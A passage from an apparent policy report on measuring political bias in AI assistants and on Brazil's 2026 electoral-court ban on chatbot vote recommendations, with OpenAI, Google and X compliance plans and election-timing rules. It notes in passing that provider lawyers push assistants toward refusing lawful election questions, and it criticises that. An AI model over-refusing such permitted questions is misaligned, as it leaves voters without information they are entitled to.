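The top four models are too close to rank, as Anthropic acknowledges. The setups also differed, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without standing instructions while the other four had theirs. Anthropic separately counted refusals, which ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. This was sensible because a model that declined every political request would treat both sides equally, much as a television show does when it stops inviting candidates.

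A Claude model did the grading, so it may have favored Claude's answers. To check, Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, and the two agreed on 92% of a sample, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some disagreements reflected different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed because one answer merely observed that the issue was complex.

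By April 2026 the scores had barely changed. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Scores this close to 100% leave little room to measure further improvement, though the test can still detect a decline.

### A two-sided test in a five-party country

OpenAI drew its test topics from the main US party platforms, and Anthropic chose issues prominent in the United States. OpenAI says early results indicate that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions. That is plausible, since an assistant can dismiss a user's view or volunteer an opinion in any language. But the questions would still need to change for other countries, because prompts on US border policy and abortion don't test how a model handles Scottish independence, which divides parties that agree on much of economic policy.

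Testing more parties also requires many more comparisons. Two parties make one pair but five make ten, so a British version of Anthropic's test covering every pairing would need 13,500 prompt pairs instead of 1,350. Automated grading makes that feasible. The harder problem is that a paired test names both sides in advance, so it cannot detect when the model leaves a party out. An assistant might write equally good essays for the Greens and for Reform UK, yet omit the Greens whenever someone asks which parties have a housing policy.

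In the Dutch data protection authority's tests of October 2025, chatbots kept putting the same two parties first, the far-right PVV and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. A left-right scale can miss this pattern because errors in both directions partly cancel out, so a model could score close to neutral while steering voters away from every party in the center. To detect it, a tester needs to record how often each party is recommended, mentioned and placed first, and compare that with what the test users' stated views would justify.

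### Is neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, presents the critics' position that every answer requires a choice of facts, words and order, and that nobody can make that choice from outside politics. Even declining to answer has effects, because the voter then gets an answer from whoever they ask next. Appel also co-wrote Anthropic's test, so some of the criticism comes from people who work on measuring neutrality. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and OpenAI reports that even its own reference answers did not score zero for bias.

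A dispute over a *Washington Post* test shows how much measurements of political bias depend on the test's design. The newspaper found that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in 80% of its answers. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the experiment and got similar results under the newspaper's conditions, which limited answers to 30 words. Without the word limit, the share fell to 62%, and without any of the newspaper's instructions, it fell to 34%. The essay then removed questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the position assigned to them, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and the share fell to 15.8%.

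That last step is open to challenge, because deciding which questions are too extreme to count requires judging where the center lies. The essay still reports that, under stricter scoring, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were at least somewhat left of center, though few were strongly so, while 81.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers were even-handed.

The political center also differs between countries. The essay notes that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded health care, which many American conservatives oppose. A model that treats it as uncontroversial is near the center in Britain and on the left in the United States. Since the same model serves both countries, tuning it to the American center would put it to the right of the British center. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes something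 similar in Claude's training, which includes lines on respecting traditional values, and interprets it as an adjustment to current political demands in the United States.

Governments may add to the pressure. An executive order by President Trump requires chatbots from companies that do business with the US government to be free of political bias. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that the order's definition of bias refers to the government's own position on contested subjects such as diversity programs. A provider that adopted this definition worldwide would apply one side of an American dispute to elections where that dispute is not an issue.

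The best reply to the critics is that impartiality law never required perfect neutrality. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* (1990) required the British regulator's rules to make clear that the duty did not demand "absolute neutrality on every issue" or indifference to basic democratic values. A broadcaster could be duly impartial between parties without being neutral about whether votes should be counted. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that full neutrality is out of reach but that a provider can approximate it, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or being open about a system's leanings.

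This reply works well for faults that people of different politics can recognize. Labour and Reform UK voters can agree that an assistant left out a candidate, wrote a weaker essay for one side or stated its own preference. It works less well for framing, because they may disagree about which word is neutral. A provider can still publish the choices it made and the country it made them for, so that critics can dispute specific choices.

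Accuracy limits how far balance can go. Ofcom's code requires "due accuracy" in news alongside impartiality, and forbids misrepresenting views or facts. If one party says an election was stolen and the courts have found no evidence of it, an assistant that gives the party's claim and the courts' finding equal space misleads the voter.

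## Complying with a law written for chatbots: Brazil in 2026

In most countries, OpenAI and Anthropic promise political neutrality voluntarily. Brazil has required a version of it since March 2026, when its electoral court, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), added AI systems to its campaign rules for the general election of 4 and 25 October. Providers had to work out which answers favor a candidate, then explain to the court in writing how they would prevent those answers.

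### The March resolution

The judges unanimously approved TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March, three days before the legal deadline for election-year rules. It amends a standing resolution on campaigning from 2019. A new paragraph, 1-C of article 28, forbids online services that offer AI systems to do any of the following, even if the user asks for it:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances;
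- give opinions, state an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favor or disfavor anyone politically, directly or indirectly;
- create or alter pictures or video to show a candidate naked or in a sexual scene;
- produce campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Paragraph 1-C has no start or end date, so it covered a question asked in April as well as one asked on the eve of the vote. The same resolution exempts messages that people send each other privately and by consent, so a Brazilian may recommend a candidate to a friend this way, but an assistant is not allowed to recommend one even when asked.

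A separate rule, paragraph 3-A of article 9-B, bans new AI-made or AI-altered content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if labelled, from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. The rule covers publishing, republishing and paid promotion, but does not mention generating. A user who asks for a cartoon of a candidate on the Saturday before the vote therefore breaks this rule only by posting it. The service carrying the post must then remove it, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

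The media rule matters little in an ordinary chat window. It matters more for Grok, which can reply in public threads on X, where any picture it posts is published immediately. ChatGPT users can also share a conversation through a link or build a public website, and either could show other people a forbidden image.

### Which answers rank or favor a candidate?

An assistant that names the best candidate breaks the rule on any reading. Answers that order candidates or omit some of them, without advising anyone how to vote, are harder to judge. The March resolution doesn't define "rank" or "favor". Read literally, the ban on ranking covers a list of candidates in order of their poll results, and the ban on disfavoring covers a true statement that a court convicted one of them.

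A reading based on the rule's purpose is narrower. Justice Nunes Marques, who presented the resolution, wrote in his reasons that paragraph 1-C stops AI providers from supplying a "recommendation" of candidates. On this reading, ranking means ordering candidates by merit or by their fit with the user, so an assistant that reports someone else's figures is not ranking candidates. The table applies both readings to seven requests, and its entries are interpretations of the text, not rulings.

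| Request | Literal reading | Reading by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| List everyone standing for president | Permitted in a neutral order | Permitted |
| Who leads in the latest registered poll? | Ranks candidates | Permitted, since the pollster produced the order |
| Which candidates for governor want to privatize the water company? | May prioritize those it names | Permitted if the list is complete |
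| Has this candidate ever been convicted? | May disfavor the candidate | Permitted if accurate |
| Which candidate is closest to my views? | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Give me five good candidates for deputy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Write a speech for my candidate | Favors the candidate | Unclear |

The literal reading goes too far, because it would stop an assistant from reporting the election results, which rank candidates by votes. It would also reach beyond chatbots, because paragraph 1-C applies to companies that offer AI systems, not to the systems themselves. It could stop Google, which offers Gemini, from ranking ordinary search results about candidates. That outcome is very unlikely, because the court's later instructions treat the paragraph as a duty for chatbots and other generative AI.

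The campaign speech is a harder case because the court's own texts conflict. In the resolution, the court assumes that campaigns will use AI. It lets them publish AI-made images and sound if they clearly disclose it. It also bans AI-made advertising that is violent toward women, a rule that would be largely unnecessary if AI systems could not produce any campaign advertising. But in its July 2026 instructions, the court asks providers for safeguards against generating content that favors a candidate, which a campaign speech does. A provider that helps a volunteer write one has a reasonable defense, but it could fail.

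When an assistant lists candidates, the cautious approach is to include all of them, in order of the numbers that Brazilian voters type into the voting machine. If the user's question narrows the list, the assistant can state the criterion and say where it found each candidate's position.

### What a compliance plan has to contain

Almost five months after the ban took effect, the court told companies how to show they were obeying it. In Ordinance 463 of 27 July, TSE (2026) required a compliance plan from large social networks, messaging services with public channels, and services that let users generate synthetic content. A company had to file if its services together had more than five million monthly active users in Brazil. The court could ask a smaller service for a simplified plan, and services that did not have to file still had to obey the ban. The ordinance came out on 30 July, and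 the plans were due seventeen days later, on 16 August.

Article 15 covers chatbots and other generative AI. A plan has to describe:

- technical safeguards that stop the system from giving opinions or producing content that favors a candidate or party, or that recommends a vote;
- safeguards against sexual content about candidates and against advertising that amounts to gender-based political violence;
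- how the company prevents and detects attempts to get around these safeguards;
- how it labels synthetic content;
- whether and how often it tests the safeguards, before and during the election period.

The first item does not mention ranking, although the article refers to the whole of paragraph 1-C. A company could therefore work through the court's list without ever saying what it takes ranking to mean. (Article 16 deals separately with restrictions that have to switch on automatically around the vote.)

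Companies may choose their own technical means, but for each measure they must give a deadline and an expected result that does not simply repeat the legal duty. TSE does not accept a company's own declaration as sufficient proof of compliance, and reserves the right to order a technical audit.

Each plan has a public part and a restricted part that only designated court staff can read. A company may restrict details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a safeguard, but the public part must at least show that the measure exists, what it does, which duty it serves and an overall figure for its results.

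#### If a company does not file

Under article 25, a company that missed the deadline would receive a notice giving it five working days to file its plan. Until it filed, the court would name the company on the court's website, bar it from the registration that services need to carry paid election content, and place it under "direct regulatory supervision". Article 26 defines this supervision as the power to ask the company for the information that should have been in the plan. The company gets at least ten working days to reply. If it doesn't, the court records a further breach and can ask again.

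These consequences are mild for a chatbot company. OpenAI bans political advertising and X bans it in Brazil, so neither had any paid election content to lose. Companies could also stall. If the court had sent its first request on 17 August, the day after the deadline, the company could have waited until 31 August to answer, less than five weeks before the first round of voting.

The ordinance sets no fines of its own but still allows lawsuits under the general election law. Filing a good plan gives a company only limited protection, because the court's declaration that a plan is fit does not create a presumption that the company obeyed the law.

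### What OpenAI, Google and X told the court

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) describes several overlapping safeguards, rather than a single election filter, to keep ChatGPT from recommending how to vote. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT should be objective by default, neither defend nor oppose political positions, and not try to manipulate anyone's political opinions. OpenAI's usage policies forbid users to campaign at scale, interfere in elections or discourage people from voting. Trained refusals, automatic checks and human reviewers enforce these rules.

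These worldwide rules don't quite match the Brazilian ban. ChatGPT could tell a user which candidate best fits their stated views without defending a position of its own or campaigning at scale. OpenAI writes that its safeguards are meant to ensure "appropriate treatment" of requests for candidate rankings and vote recommendations, but its section on the subject doesn't explain what that treatment is. The section's practical example is an easier case, in which ChatGPT should refuse or redirect a request for messages urging a group of voters to support a candidate.

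That section does not define ranking either. But it includes OpenAI's promise to show live vote counts from the Associated Press in Brazil on election night, so the company evidently does not think the ban covers every ordered list of candidates.

OpenAI adapted its rules on campaign work to Brazil. It normally lets campaign staff use ChatGPT to draft speeches and think up slogans. Under the plan, they may do so in Brazil only if the work doesn't favor candidates or otherwise break Brazilian election law. This leaves much unclear, since a campaign slogan is meant to favor its candidate.

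#### Apps and developers

OpenAI applies the safeguards to what ChatGPT produces, including search answers, images, voice conversations and custom GPTs. It excludes material that other companies show through apps inside ChatGPT. The plan lists candidate rankings and vote recommendations as examples of content for which those companies, not OpenAI, are responsible.

OpenAI argues that it neither generates this content nor controls how the apps work. OpenAI does not write the apps' rankings, but voters see them in the ChatGPT window, it could refuse to carry apps that give voting advice, and the Brazilian ban extends to indirect favoring. The exclusion also stops helping OpenAI once ChatGPT summarizes an app's ranking in its own words, because the summary is ChatGPT's output.

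The plan also leaves out business versions and the API, the connection through which developers build their own products on OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's view, a start-up that builds an election chatbot this way is responsible for it. The ban's wording supports this, since it applies to the service that offers the AI system. But a start-up's chatbot is likely to have far fewer than five million users in Brazil, so the start-up would be subject to the ban but would not have to tell the court how it complies unless the court asked.

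#### What OpenAI redacted

The public version of the plan lists 35 measures on AI in a table. OpenAI redacted the last column, on monitoring and evidence of results, in every row. In two rows it redacted everything, including the name of the measure. These redactions are hard to reconcile with the ordinance, which requires each measure's existence and an overall result to stay public.

The ordinance lets companies supply results from the campaign later, and OpenAI could point out that none existed in August. But companies are also expected under the ordinance to describe beforehand how they will collect the figures, which is the kind of information the column was for. Some of the secrecy is sensible, since details of a filter can help people evade it. It is less clear why evidence about the ban on political advertising should be secret.

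The main public data on neutrality come from OpenAI's 2025 political-bias test, which uses American topics and is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT discusses Brazilian candidates. A Brazilian version would also have to count a refusal to recommend a candidate as correct.

#### Google and Gemini

Google's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers YouTube, Google Search and the company's assistant, Gemini Apps. Search includes AI Overviews (written summaries above the results) and AI Mode (where users converse with the model). The plan does not list Google's tools for developers.

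According to Google, Gemini should not adopt opinions or beliefs of its own. On subjective matters, such as what is better or worse, it should offer several perspectives when the user hasn't asked for a particular one. Google acknowledges that the model may still reflect one-sided views on political controversies because it learns from the internet. The company says it uses feedback on such answers in training. Google also relies on standing instructions, filters, and answers based on reliable sources.

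This policy is reasonable in general, but its exception for users who ask for a particular viewpoint is a problem in Brazil, where the ban applies even when the user asks. A request to "make the case for this candidate" would fall under the exception. To comply, Gemini needs a stricter rule for candidates than for other subjective matters.

Google has a similar difficulty in Search. Its plan lists ten kinds of content that the company keeps out of prominent features such as AI Overviews, though they may still appear in ordinary results. The list includes hate speech and manipulated media that could damage trust in an election, but not vote recommendations, so Google has to prevent those by other means.

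#### X and Grok

X's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed by the local company X Brasil, covers both the social network and Grok. It describes Grok as the product of a separate company, SpaceXAI, and states that X Brasil has no technical or legal means of intervening in how X or Grok works. X Brasil offers to act as the link between the court and the companies behind X and Grok. This gives the court a contact, which it lacked when X had no legal representative in Brazil in 2024, but X Brasil cannot change an answer or test a safeguard.

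The plan's risk assessment mentions these safeguards for Grok: filtering of training data, refusal policies, checks on questions and answers, adversarial testing and continuous monitoring. It rates twelve risks to the election, from deepfakes to politically motivated government requests, but not the risk that Grok itself might favor a candidate. X expected all its election controls to be fully working by 4 October, the day of the first round and seven weeks after the campaign began.

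X planned a more drastic change to its social network. From 14 August until the second round, it would keep candidates' official accounts and all their posts out of the recommended "For You" feed unless the user already followed them. It published the filter's code so that anyone could check the criterion. X did not present the filter as a response to paragraph 1-C, but recommending no candidates is one way to obey a ban on prioritizing them.

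Such a filter applies to every candidate but affects them unequally. A president with millions of followers hardly needs recommendations, whereas an unknown challenger may have few other ways to reach new voters on X. An assistant that refused to discuss any candidate would have the same problem, because users would be left with the names they already knew.

| | OpenAI | Google | X |
|---|---|---|---|
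| AI services covered | ChatGPT, including search, custom GPTs, images and voice | Gemini Apps, AI Mode, AI Overviews | Grok |
| Stated approach to political answers | Objective by default; refuses or redirects campaign persuasion | No opinions of its own; several perspectives unless the user asks for one | Refusal policies, with checks on questions and answers |
| Outside the plan's main scope | Other companies' content in apps, developer access, business use | Developer tools, which the plan does not list | Nothing named for Grok, but X Brasil disclaims control over it |

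### Keeping algorithms out of the voter's decision

The TSE justifies the ban in one clause, as a way to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how voters make up their minds. Elsewhere in his reasons, Nunes Marques defended campaigning in the "real world", saying that algorithms and the manipulations common online cannot affect it.

There is a good argument for this, since a small lean in a widely used model can affect many votes without the voters or the losing candidates noticing. The Dutch tests of 2025 show that the danger is real. The companies also concede that they cannot rule it out, and OpenAI warns in its plan that no safeguard removes every error.

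The objection that the ban deprives voters of information is strongest for the races they know least about. On 4 October, Brazilians voted for a president, a governor, two senators, a federal deputy and a state deputy. In 2022, more than a thousand people stood for federal deputy in the state of São Paulo alone. An assistant can compare four candidates for governor without ranking them, but a neutral comparison of a thousand candidates would be too long to read. To give a useful answer, the assistant has to choose which candidates to include, and the ban forbids choosing them by how well they match the voter's views.

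A voter who gets no help from an assistant may turn to a social media feed or search results, which algorithms also rank, or to a relative or pastor, whose advice the court has no wish to regulate. The ban makes the voter's decision more independent only if the assistant's advice would have been worse than these alternatives. That is plausible if the model has a hidden political bias, but doubtful if it shows every candidate's recorded positions and explains how it compared them.

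The ban still allows assistants to explain how to vote, where to go and what a senator does. Demand for this information is large. According to Google, Brazilians saw its panels on voting and on getting a voter card almost 240 million times during the 2022 election. Neutral accounts of a candidate's record and program should also be allowed.

Vague wording may also keep some of this lawful information from voters. Providers' lawyers will tend to prefer refusal, because one forbidden answer risks a court case, while refusing a lawful question risks only annoying a user. The ordinance could have offset this by making companies report how often their assistants refuse questions they could lawfully answer. Article 13 calls for similar information from services that remove users' posts, covering false positives, meaning lawful content wrongly treated as a violation, but article 15 has no equivalent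 for chatbots.

The two texts also set different standards. The resolution forbids every recommendation, however rare, while the ordinance requires diligence and does not expect companies to guarantee results that depend on factors beyond their reasonable control. Diligence is the more sensible standard for software that answers partly at random, but the ordinance cannot protect a company if a rival party sues it under the resolution.

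A narrower rule would have served the court's purpose nearly as well. The EU's AI Act allows tools that match voters with parties if they meet safety requirements. Brazil could similarly have banned unrequested recommendations and hidden favoritism but allowed matching tools that include every candidate and publish their method. The court's rule is quicker to apply, however, because a company can program a refusal in days, while checking a matching method for thousands of candidates would have taken much of the campaign.

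### Enforcing a ban on private answers

Brazilian election judges are used to ordering platforms to take down posts. That remedy does not suit an assistant's reply, which only one user may have seen. OpenAI asks that an order identify the content, account or link specifically enough for the company to find it, which a rival party can rarely do for somebody else's conversation. A more useful order would require the provider to change how its assistant answers everyone in Brazil. The complaining party could support its request with its own test questions.

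Favoritism by an assistant would still be difficult to prove. The March resolution lets a judge shift the burden of proof in cases about synthetic content if the accuser would find it too hard to show that the content was manipulated. This provision covers breaches of several articles, but not article 28. A party that accuses an assistant of favoring its opponent therefore has to prove it under the ordinary rules, perhaps from a handful of screenshots, while the provider holds the records that would show whether the answer was typical.

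The ordinance also asks companies how they would spread a court-ordered correction, and how its reach would compare with that of the original content. OpenAI answered that these requirements have limited application to ChatGPT, which has no public feed. The company could presumably notify users who had received a bad answer, but it would first have to search private conversations to find them.

Some of the deadlines are too long for a voting weekend. A company has three days after discovering an extraordinary risk to the election to report it. If it had found on Saturday 3 October that its assistant was recommending a candidate, it could have waited until Tuesday, two days after the vote, to tell the court. Judges can set shorter deadlines in court orders, and OpenAI's plan commits the company to meeting them.

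Neither the paragraph on recommendations nor the ordinance sets a fine for a forbidden answer, which also affects how seriously a provider takes the ban. The lack of a fixed penalty leaves room for proportion, since one stray recommendation among millions of answers hardly deserves the same treatment as a deliberate instruction to favor a party. It also makes the risk hard to estimate. A company might expect only an order to fix the problem, but it will also remember that Brazil blocked X nationwide in 2024.

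Companies have until 19 December 2026 to report to the court on how they carried out their plans. They must give the final result for each measure, explain any important departure from the plan, and describe technical failures during the election period. They must publish whatever they have not classified as restricted. However, TSE specifically allows them to leave out the detailed results of their tests on chatbot safeguards, and it does not require them to report how often an assistant recommended a candidate or refused to. The public will therefore have to rely mainly on tests by outsiders to find out whether assistants comply with the ban on recommending candidates.

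## Establishing which election, place and hour apply

A provider can follow Brazil's ban on AI vote recommendations all year, but most silence periods and opinion poll bans last only hours or days and apply only within certain borders. To apply one, the provider's software must determine which election the user means, where the user is, and whether the rule is in force at that moment. Users rarely supply this information, and a question like "Who is the best candidate?" includes no country or date.

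### What each signal reveals

Every request reaches the assistant from a network address. Internet companies assign these numbers in blocks, which commercial databases match to countries. MaxMind, which sells one of the best-known databases, advertises 99.8% accuracy for countries and much lower accuracy for regions and cities. These figures cover addresses in general, and accuracy may differ for an assistant's users. Google uses the uploader's address to count removed YouTube videos by country. It told Brazil's electoral court that the address generally matches the user's location unless the user has a VPN (a service that relays traffic through another place) or a similar relay, but it gave no error rate.

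| Signal | What it suggests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection enters the internet | VPNs, company networks, phones roaming abroad |
| Account country | Where the user signed up or pays | Emigrants, travelers, people who use the assistant without an account |
| Device settings | Time zone and region, or exact position if the user allows it | Settings left unchanged after a move, permission refused |
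| Language | A group of possible countries | Portuguese, Spanish and English each cover many elections |
| Election named in the question | Which vote the user means | Many questions name none, and the user may be anywhere |

Combining signals helps to establish where a user is. Google works out a YouTube user's current location from the device's position, the home and work addresses saved in the account, and the network address, to make search results more relevant. But several signals can be wrong for the same reason. An emigrant's language and account country may both point to the old country, in which case a majority vote among the signals would override a correct network address.

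Even when an assistant reliably knows which country a user is in, that is sometimes not enough to determine whether a restriction is in force. India's silence periods start and end area by area, and Canada's election-day advertising ban ends district by district.

### Voter, place or election

Most election-speech rules depend on where someone publishes and which election the words concern, and few depend on whether the listener is entitled to vote. France's polling ban, for example, covers polls made public on French territory. Brazil's ban on recommendations concerns candidates, so the user's location matters less. Singapore's rules on online election advertising also depend on the speaker's nationality.

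Polish citizens in the Americas vote at consulates on Saturday, while campaign silence is in force in Poland. If a provider applied the rules of each user's nationality, its assistant would limit what it told a Polish voter in Chicago about the election while she was deciding how to vote. Polish petty-offence law mainly covers acts in Poland, so the provider can reasonably apply American rules to her. But if a Brazilian in Lisbon asks whom to choose for president, it is more cautious to apply Brazil's ban, because the ban concerns favoring candidates and his vote counts in the same contest as one cast in São Paulo.

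A Ukrainian living in Kraków cannot vote in Poland's parliamentary election, but the silence period still covers what people publish there. If the provider treats its assistant's replies as public, it should treat her question about Polish parties as it would a Polish citizen's. Asking for her nationality would collect sensitive information without changing the answer.

A Polish tourist in Prague is outside the territory where Poland's campaign silence applies, but her phone may appear to be in Poland because mobile operators usually route roaming data through the home country. On her hotel's wireless network, the same phone appears to be in the Czech Republic. The restrictions could therefore switch on and off within one conversation as she moves between the two networks.

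Someone in Rome who uses a VPN to connect through Zurich is still in Italy, and the Italian polling ban still covers what a publisher sends there. The provider has a good excuse if every signal pointed to Switzerland, but not if the user had just mentioned voting in Rome that weekend. Courts are aware of VPN use, and when Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in 2024, it threatened to fine people R$50,000 a day for using a VPN to reach the service.

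A reporter in London may ask for the latest Italian polls during Italy's 15-day ban. She can lawfully read and publish them in Britain, so withholding them would be over-refusal (declining to answer a lawful and useful question). Her colleague in Rome gets no exemption for being a journalist. AGCOM has penalized a newspaper there for its fact-check.

Poland's campaign silence rule applies on the Saturday before an election, but it does not cover a Warsaw user's question about candidates for governor of Texas. An assistant that relied only on the user's location would restrict the answer for no reason.

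For an ordinary silence period or polling ban, both the place and the election have to match before the provider restricts anything, but under a rule like Brazil's, only the election has to match.

### Getting the hour right

Election rules don't all use the same clock to set when they start and end. Legislators can avoid confusion by stating which time applies to each office, as Brazil's rule on exit polls does, so that a programmer can code the rule without guessing. According to a summary of the 2020 version by the broadcasters' association ACAERT, the media could publish exit polls for president only after the scheduled end of voting throughout the country, and those for other offices from 5 p.m. local time.

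The provider's servers usually keep universal time, so someone has to convert the local times in each rule. Midnight in Warsaw is 10 p.m. universal time in summer and 11 p.m. in winter. Storing a fixed difference between two places is risky because clocks change. Lisbon was four hours ahead of Brasília during the first round of Brazil's election on 4 October 2026, but only three hours ahead during the runoff on 25 October, the day European clocks went back. Software that had stored the four-hour difference would have been an hour off in the runoff for Brazilians voting in Portugal.

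An election can also take place on more than one day. Guadeloupe votes on Saturday in French presidential elections, so its silent eve is Friday, while in Paris it is Saturday. India votes in phases, so each area needs a separate entry. Polls can also close later than scheduled, as they did in Seville in May 2026, so a provider should lift a ban on early results only after the electoral authority confirms that voting has ended.

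Many people vote early or by post before a silence period begins, and some of them ask for advice on the day they fill in the ballot. The official voting day determines when the silence period starts, so it doesn't start earlier for them. A provider has no reason to ask whether a user has already voted, since the answer would not change the rule.

A runoff needs its own entry only if it takes place. One Brazilian state may elect its governor in the first round while a neighboring state holds a runoff. Software that applies restrictions for every possible runoff will restrict answers about contests that have already ended.

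The model has no clock, and without a date in its instructions it may answer as if the present were close to the end of its training. Supplying the date at the start of a conversation is not enough, because a user can begin on Friday evening and continue after midnight. The provider's software should compare the current time with the rule before every answer and pass the model only the result. It should use the server's clock, since a user can change the clock on a phone.

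### Brazil's demand for an automatic switch

Article 16 of the TSE's Ordinance 463 makes dealing with some of these difficulties a legal requirement. It covers three restrictions around the vote: blocking the reposting and paid promotion of AI-made content, suspending chatbots and avatars that are not identified as such, and switching off paid advertisements.

A company's compliance plan must describe the mechanism that switches these restrictions on automatically, the interfaces and formats it covers, and the controls that prevent improper exceptions caused by differences in location, system clock or interface. For example, the restrictions might fail to apply when a user in Recife connects through Miami, when a server runs on the wrong time zone, or when a company blocks a picture on its website but not in its phone app.

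The company also needs a contingency plan in case the automatic switch fails. The plan must state what triggers it, who is responsible, how long a manual shutdown may take at most, how preventive blocking works, and how the company will report and correct the failure. These demands are sensible because a switch that fails on Thursday night may otherwise go unnoticed until after the vote.

#### When exactly is the window?

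Before a company can program an assistant to apply a ban, it has to know when the ban starts and ends. The TSE's ban on posting new AI-made content about candidates and public figures covers the period between the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after "o término do pleito", the end of the election. On 4 October, voting in Brazil ran from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Brasília time. The table converts four possible readings of the rule into dates and times.

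| Reading | Start, Brasília time | End, Brasília time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both periods count from the end of voting in Brazil | Thursday 1 October, 5 p.m. | Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. | 96 hours |
| 72 hours before voting opens, 24 hours after it ends | Thursday 1 October, 8 a.m. | Monday 5 October, 5 p.m. | 105 hours |
| Three whole days before election day, one whole day after | Thursday 1 October, midnight at the start of the day | Monday 5 October, midnight at the end of the day | 120 hours |
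| Both periods count from the end of voting abroad | Thursday 1 October, 9 p.m. | Monday 5 October, 9 p.m. | 96 hours |

The first reading fits the grammar best, because "the end" applies to both periods. O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) uses this reading and counts the 72 hours back from the end of voting. An interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) refers more loosely to 72 hours before and 24 hours after the election, and the free-expression organization Artigo 19 (2026) describes the window in similar terms, relative to the vote. Both descriptions fit the second reading better. Artigo 19 also has reservations about the length of the window.

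The fourth reading arises because Brazilians abroad vote for president until 5 p.m. local time, which on the west coast of the United States was 9 p.m. in Brasília. Posting a picture of a candidate at 10 a.m. on Thursday was therefore forbidden under two of the four readings.

"Pleito" can also mean the whole election, including the runoff. In that sense, the ban would begin only on 22 October and would not cover the first round, which the court can hardly have intended. Elsewhere, the ordinance treats both voting weekends as sensitive, so a company should have expected a second ban period from 5 p.m. on 22 October to 5 p.m. on 26 October.

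Paid promotion has a different timetable. *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024), a guide to the campaign rules, describes a ban from 48 hours before the election to 24 hours after it. A service that sold political promotion would therefore have had to track both timetables.

The safest setting for AI-made content was the 120-hour reading, extended at the end to cover other time zones. Users would have lost about a day of lawful posting. That is a small restriction for a social network's picture filter, but the same caution would be much harder to justify for ordinary answers about candidates.

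#### How OpenAI, X and Google answered

OpenAI argued that article 16 does not apply to ChatGPT, so it offered neither an automatic switch nor a contingency plan. The ordinance allows this if a company gives specific reasons for the exclusion, and OpenAI addressed each of its services. It said that ChatGPT is not an unidentified chatbot, because users can tell what it is from its name and a permanent notice that it can make mistakes. It also said that its image tool creates pictures but does not publish them, and that it bans all political advertisements.

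These arguments are convincing for a private chat but weaker for shared conversation links, public custom GPTs and ChatGPT Sites, which OpenAI launched in Brazil in July 2026 for building and publishing websites. OpenAI acknowledged that these features could raise borderline questions, but said they do not make ChatGPT a general service for distributing content. It compared its role in ChatGPT Sites to a web host's, with the user responsible for what appears. Yet if OpenAI received a complaint about a candidate's AI-made picture on such a site, it would have to know whether the window was open before deciding what to do.

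X promised to limit Grok's creation of candidates' pictures and other media while the window was open, with mechanisms to help restrict Grok's publication of such images "no país" (in the country). It also promised to give reports of AI-made content top priority. Its section on the window gives no clock times, no controls for location or clock errors, and no contingency plan. The section does not specify whether "in the country" refers to the person requesting the image or the people who can see it. It is therefore unclear whether the restriction would apply if a Brazilian in Lisbon asked Grok for a picture in a public thread that people in Brazil were reading.

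Google's plan does not address article 16. Google has barred election advertisements in Brazil since 1 May 2024, so it had no paid political promotion to switch off. But the ban on new AI-made content plainly covers videos that users post on YouTube. If Google thought its existing rules were enough, or that the article did not apply, the ordinance required it to explain why.

One way to avoid timing errors is to apply a restriction all year, as X and Google do by banning political advertisements in Brazil. A provider can do this with any restriction that barely inconveniences users outside the election period, but not with a restriction on polls, which most voters may lawfully read for most of the year.

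### A decision procedure

The following procedure deals with the election first, because that often makes the user's location irrelevant.

1. Identify the election from the question and the earlier conversation. If several elections fit and the difference matters, ask the user which one they mean.
2. Look up that election in a calendar that people maintain and check against official notices. Each entry should give the forbidden act, the exact start and end, the time zone, and whether the rule depends on place.
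3. Check the server's time. If no restriction on this kind of answer is in force, answer normally.
4. If the restriction applies wherever the user is, as Brazil's ban on recommendations probably does, apply it.
5. If it depends on place, estimate the country from the network address and compare that with one other signal, such as the account country.
6. If the two signals agree, follow them. If they disagree, ask the user where they are now and accept the answer, unless the conversation clearly contradicts it.
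7. Repeat the time check before the next answer, and give named staff the power to switch the restriction on or off by hand if the software fails.

A user can lie at step 6, but anyone determined to see a forbidden poll can also use a VPN or open a foreign newspaper, so stricter checks would mostly inconvenience everyone else.

### What a 1% error would do

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 million people use an assistant on a Saturday when one country observes campaign silence, and that 5 million of them are in that country. There, 4% (200,000 people) ask for something the rule restricts. Elsewhere, 0.1% (95,000 people) make such a request about that country's election, and 2% (1.9 million people) ask about any election.

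The software gets the location wrong for 1% of users in each group. In the worst case, whenever it gets the location wrong for someone outside the silent country, it places them in that country.

| | 1% error | 0.2% error |
|---|---|---|
| People in the country whom the restriction misses | 2,000 | 400 |
| People elsewhere whom it silences wrongly, if the software checks the election first | 950 | 190 |
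| People elsewhere whom it silences wrongly, if the software checks only location | 19,000 | 3,800 |

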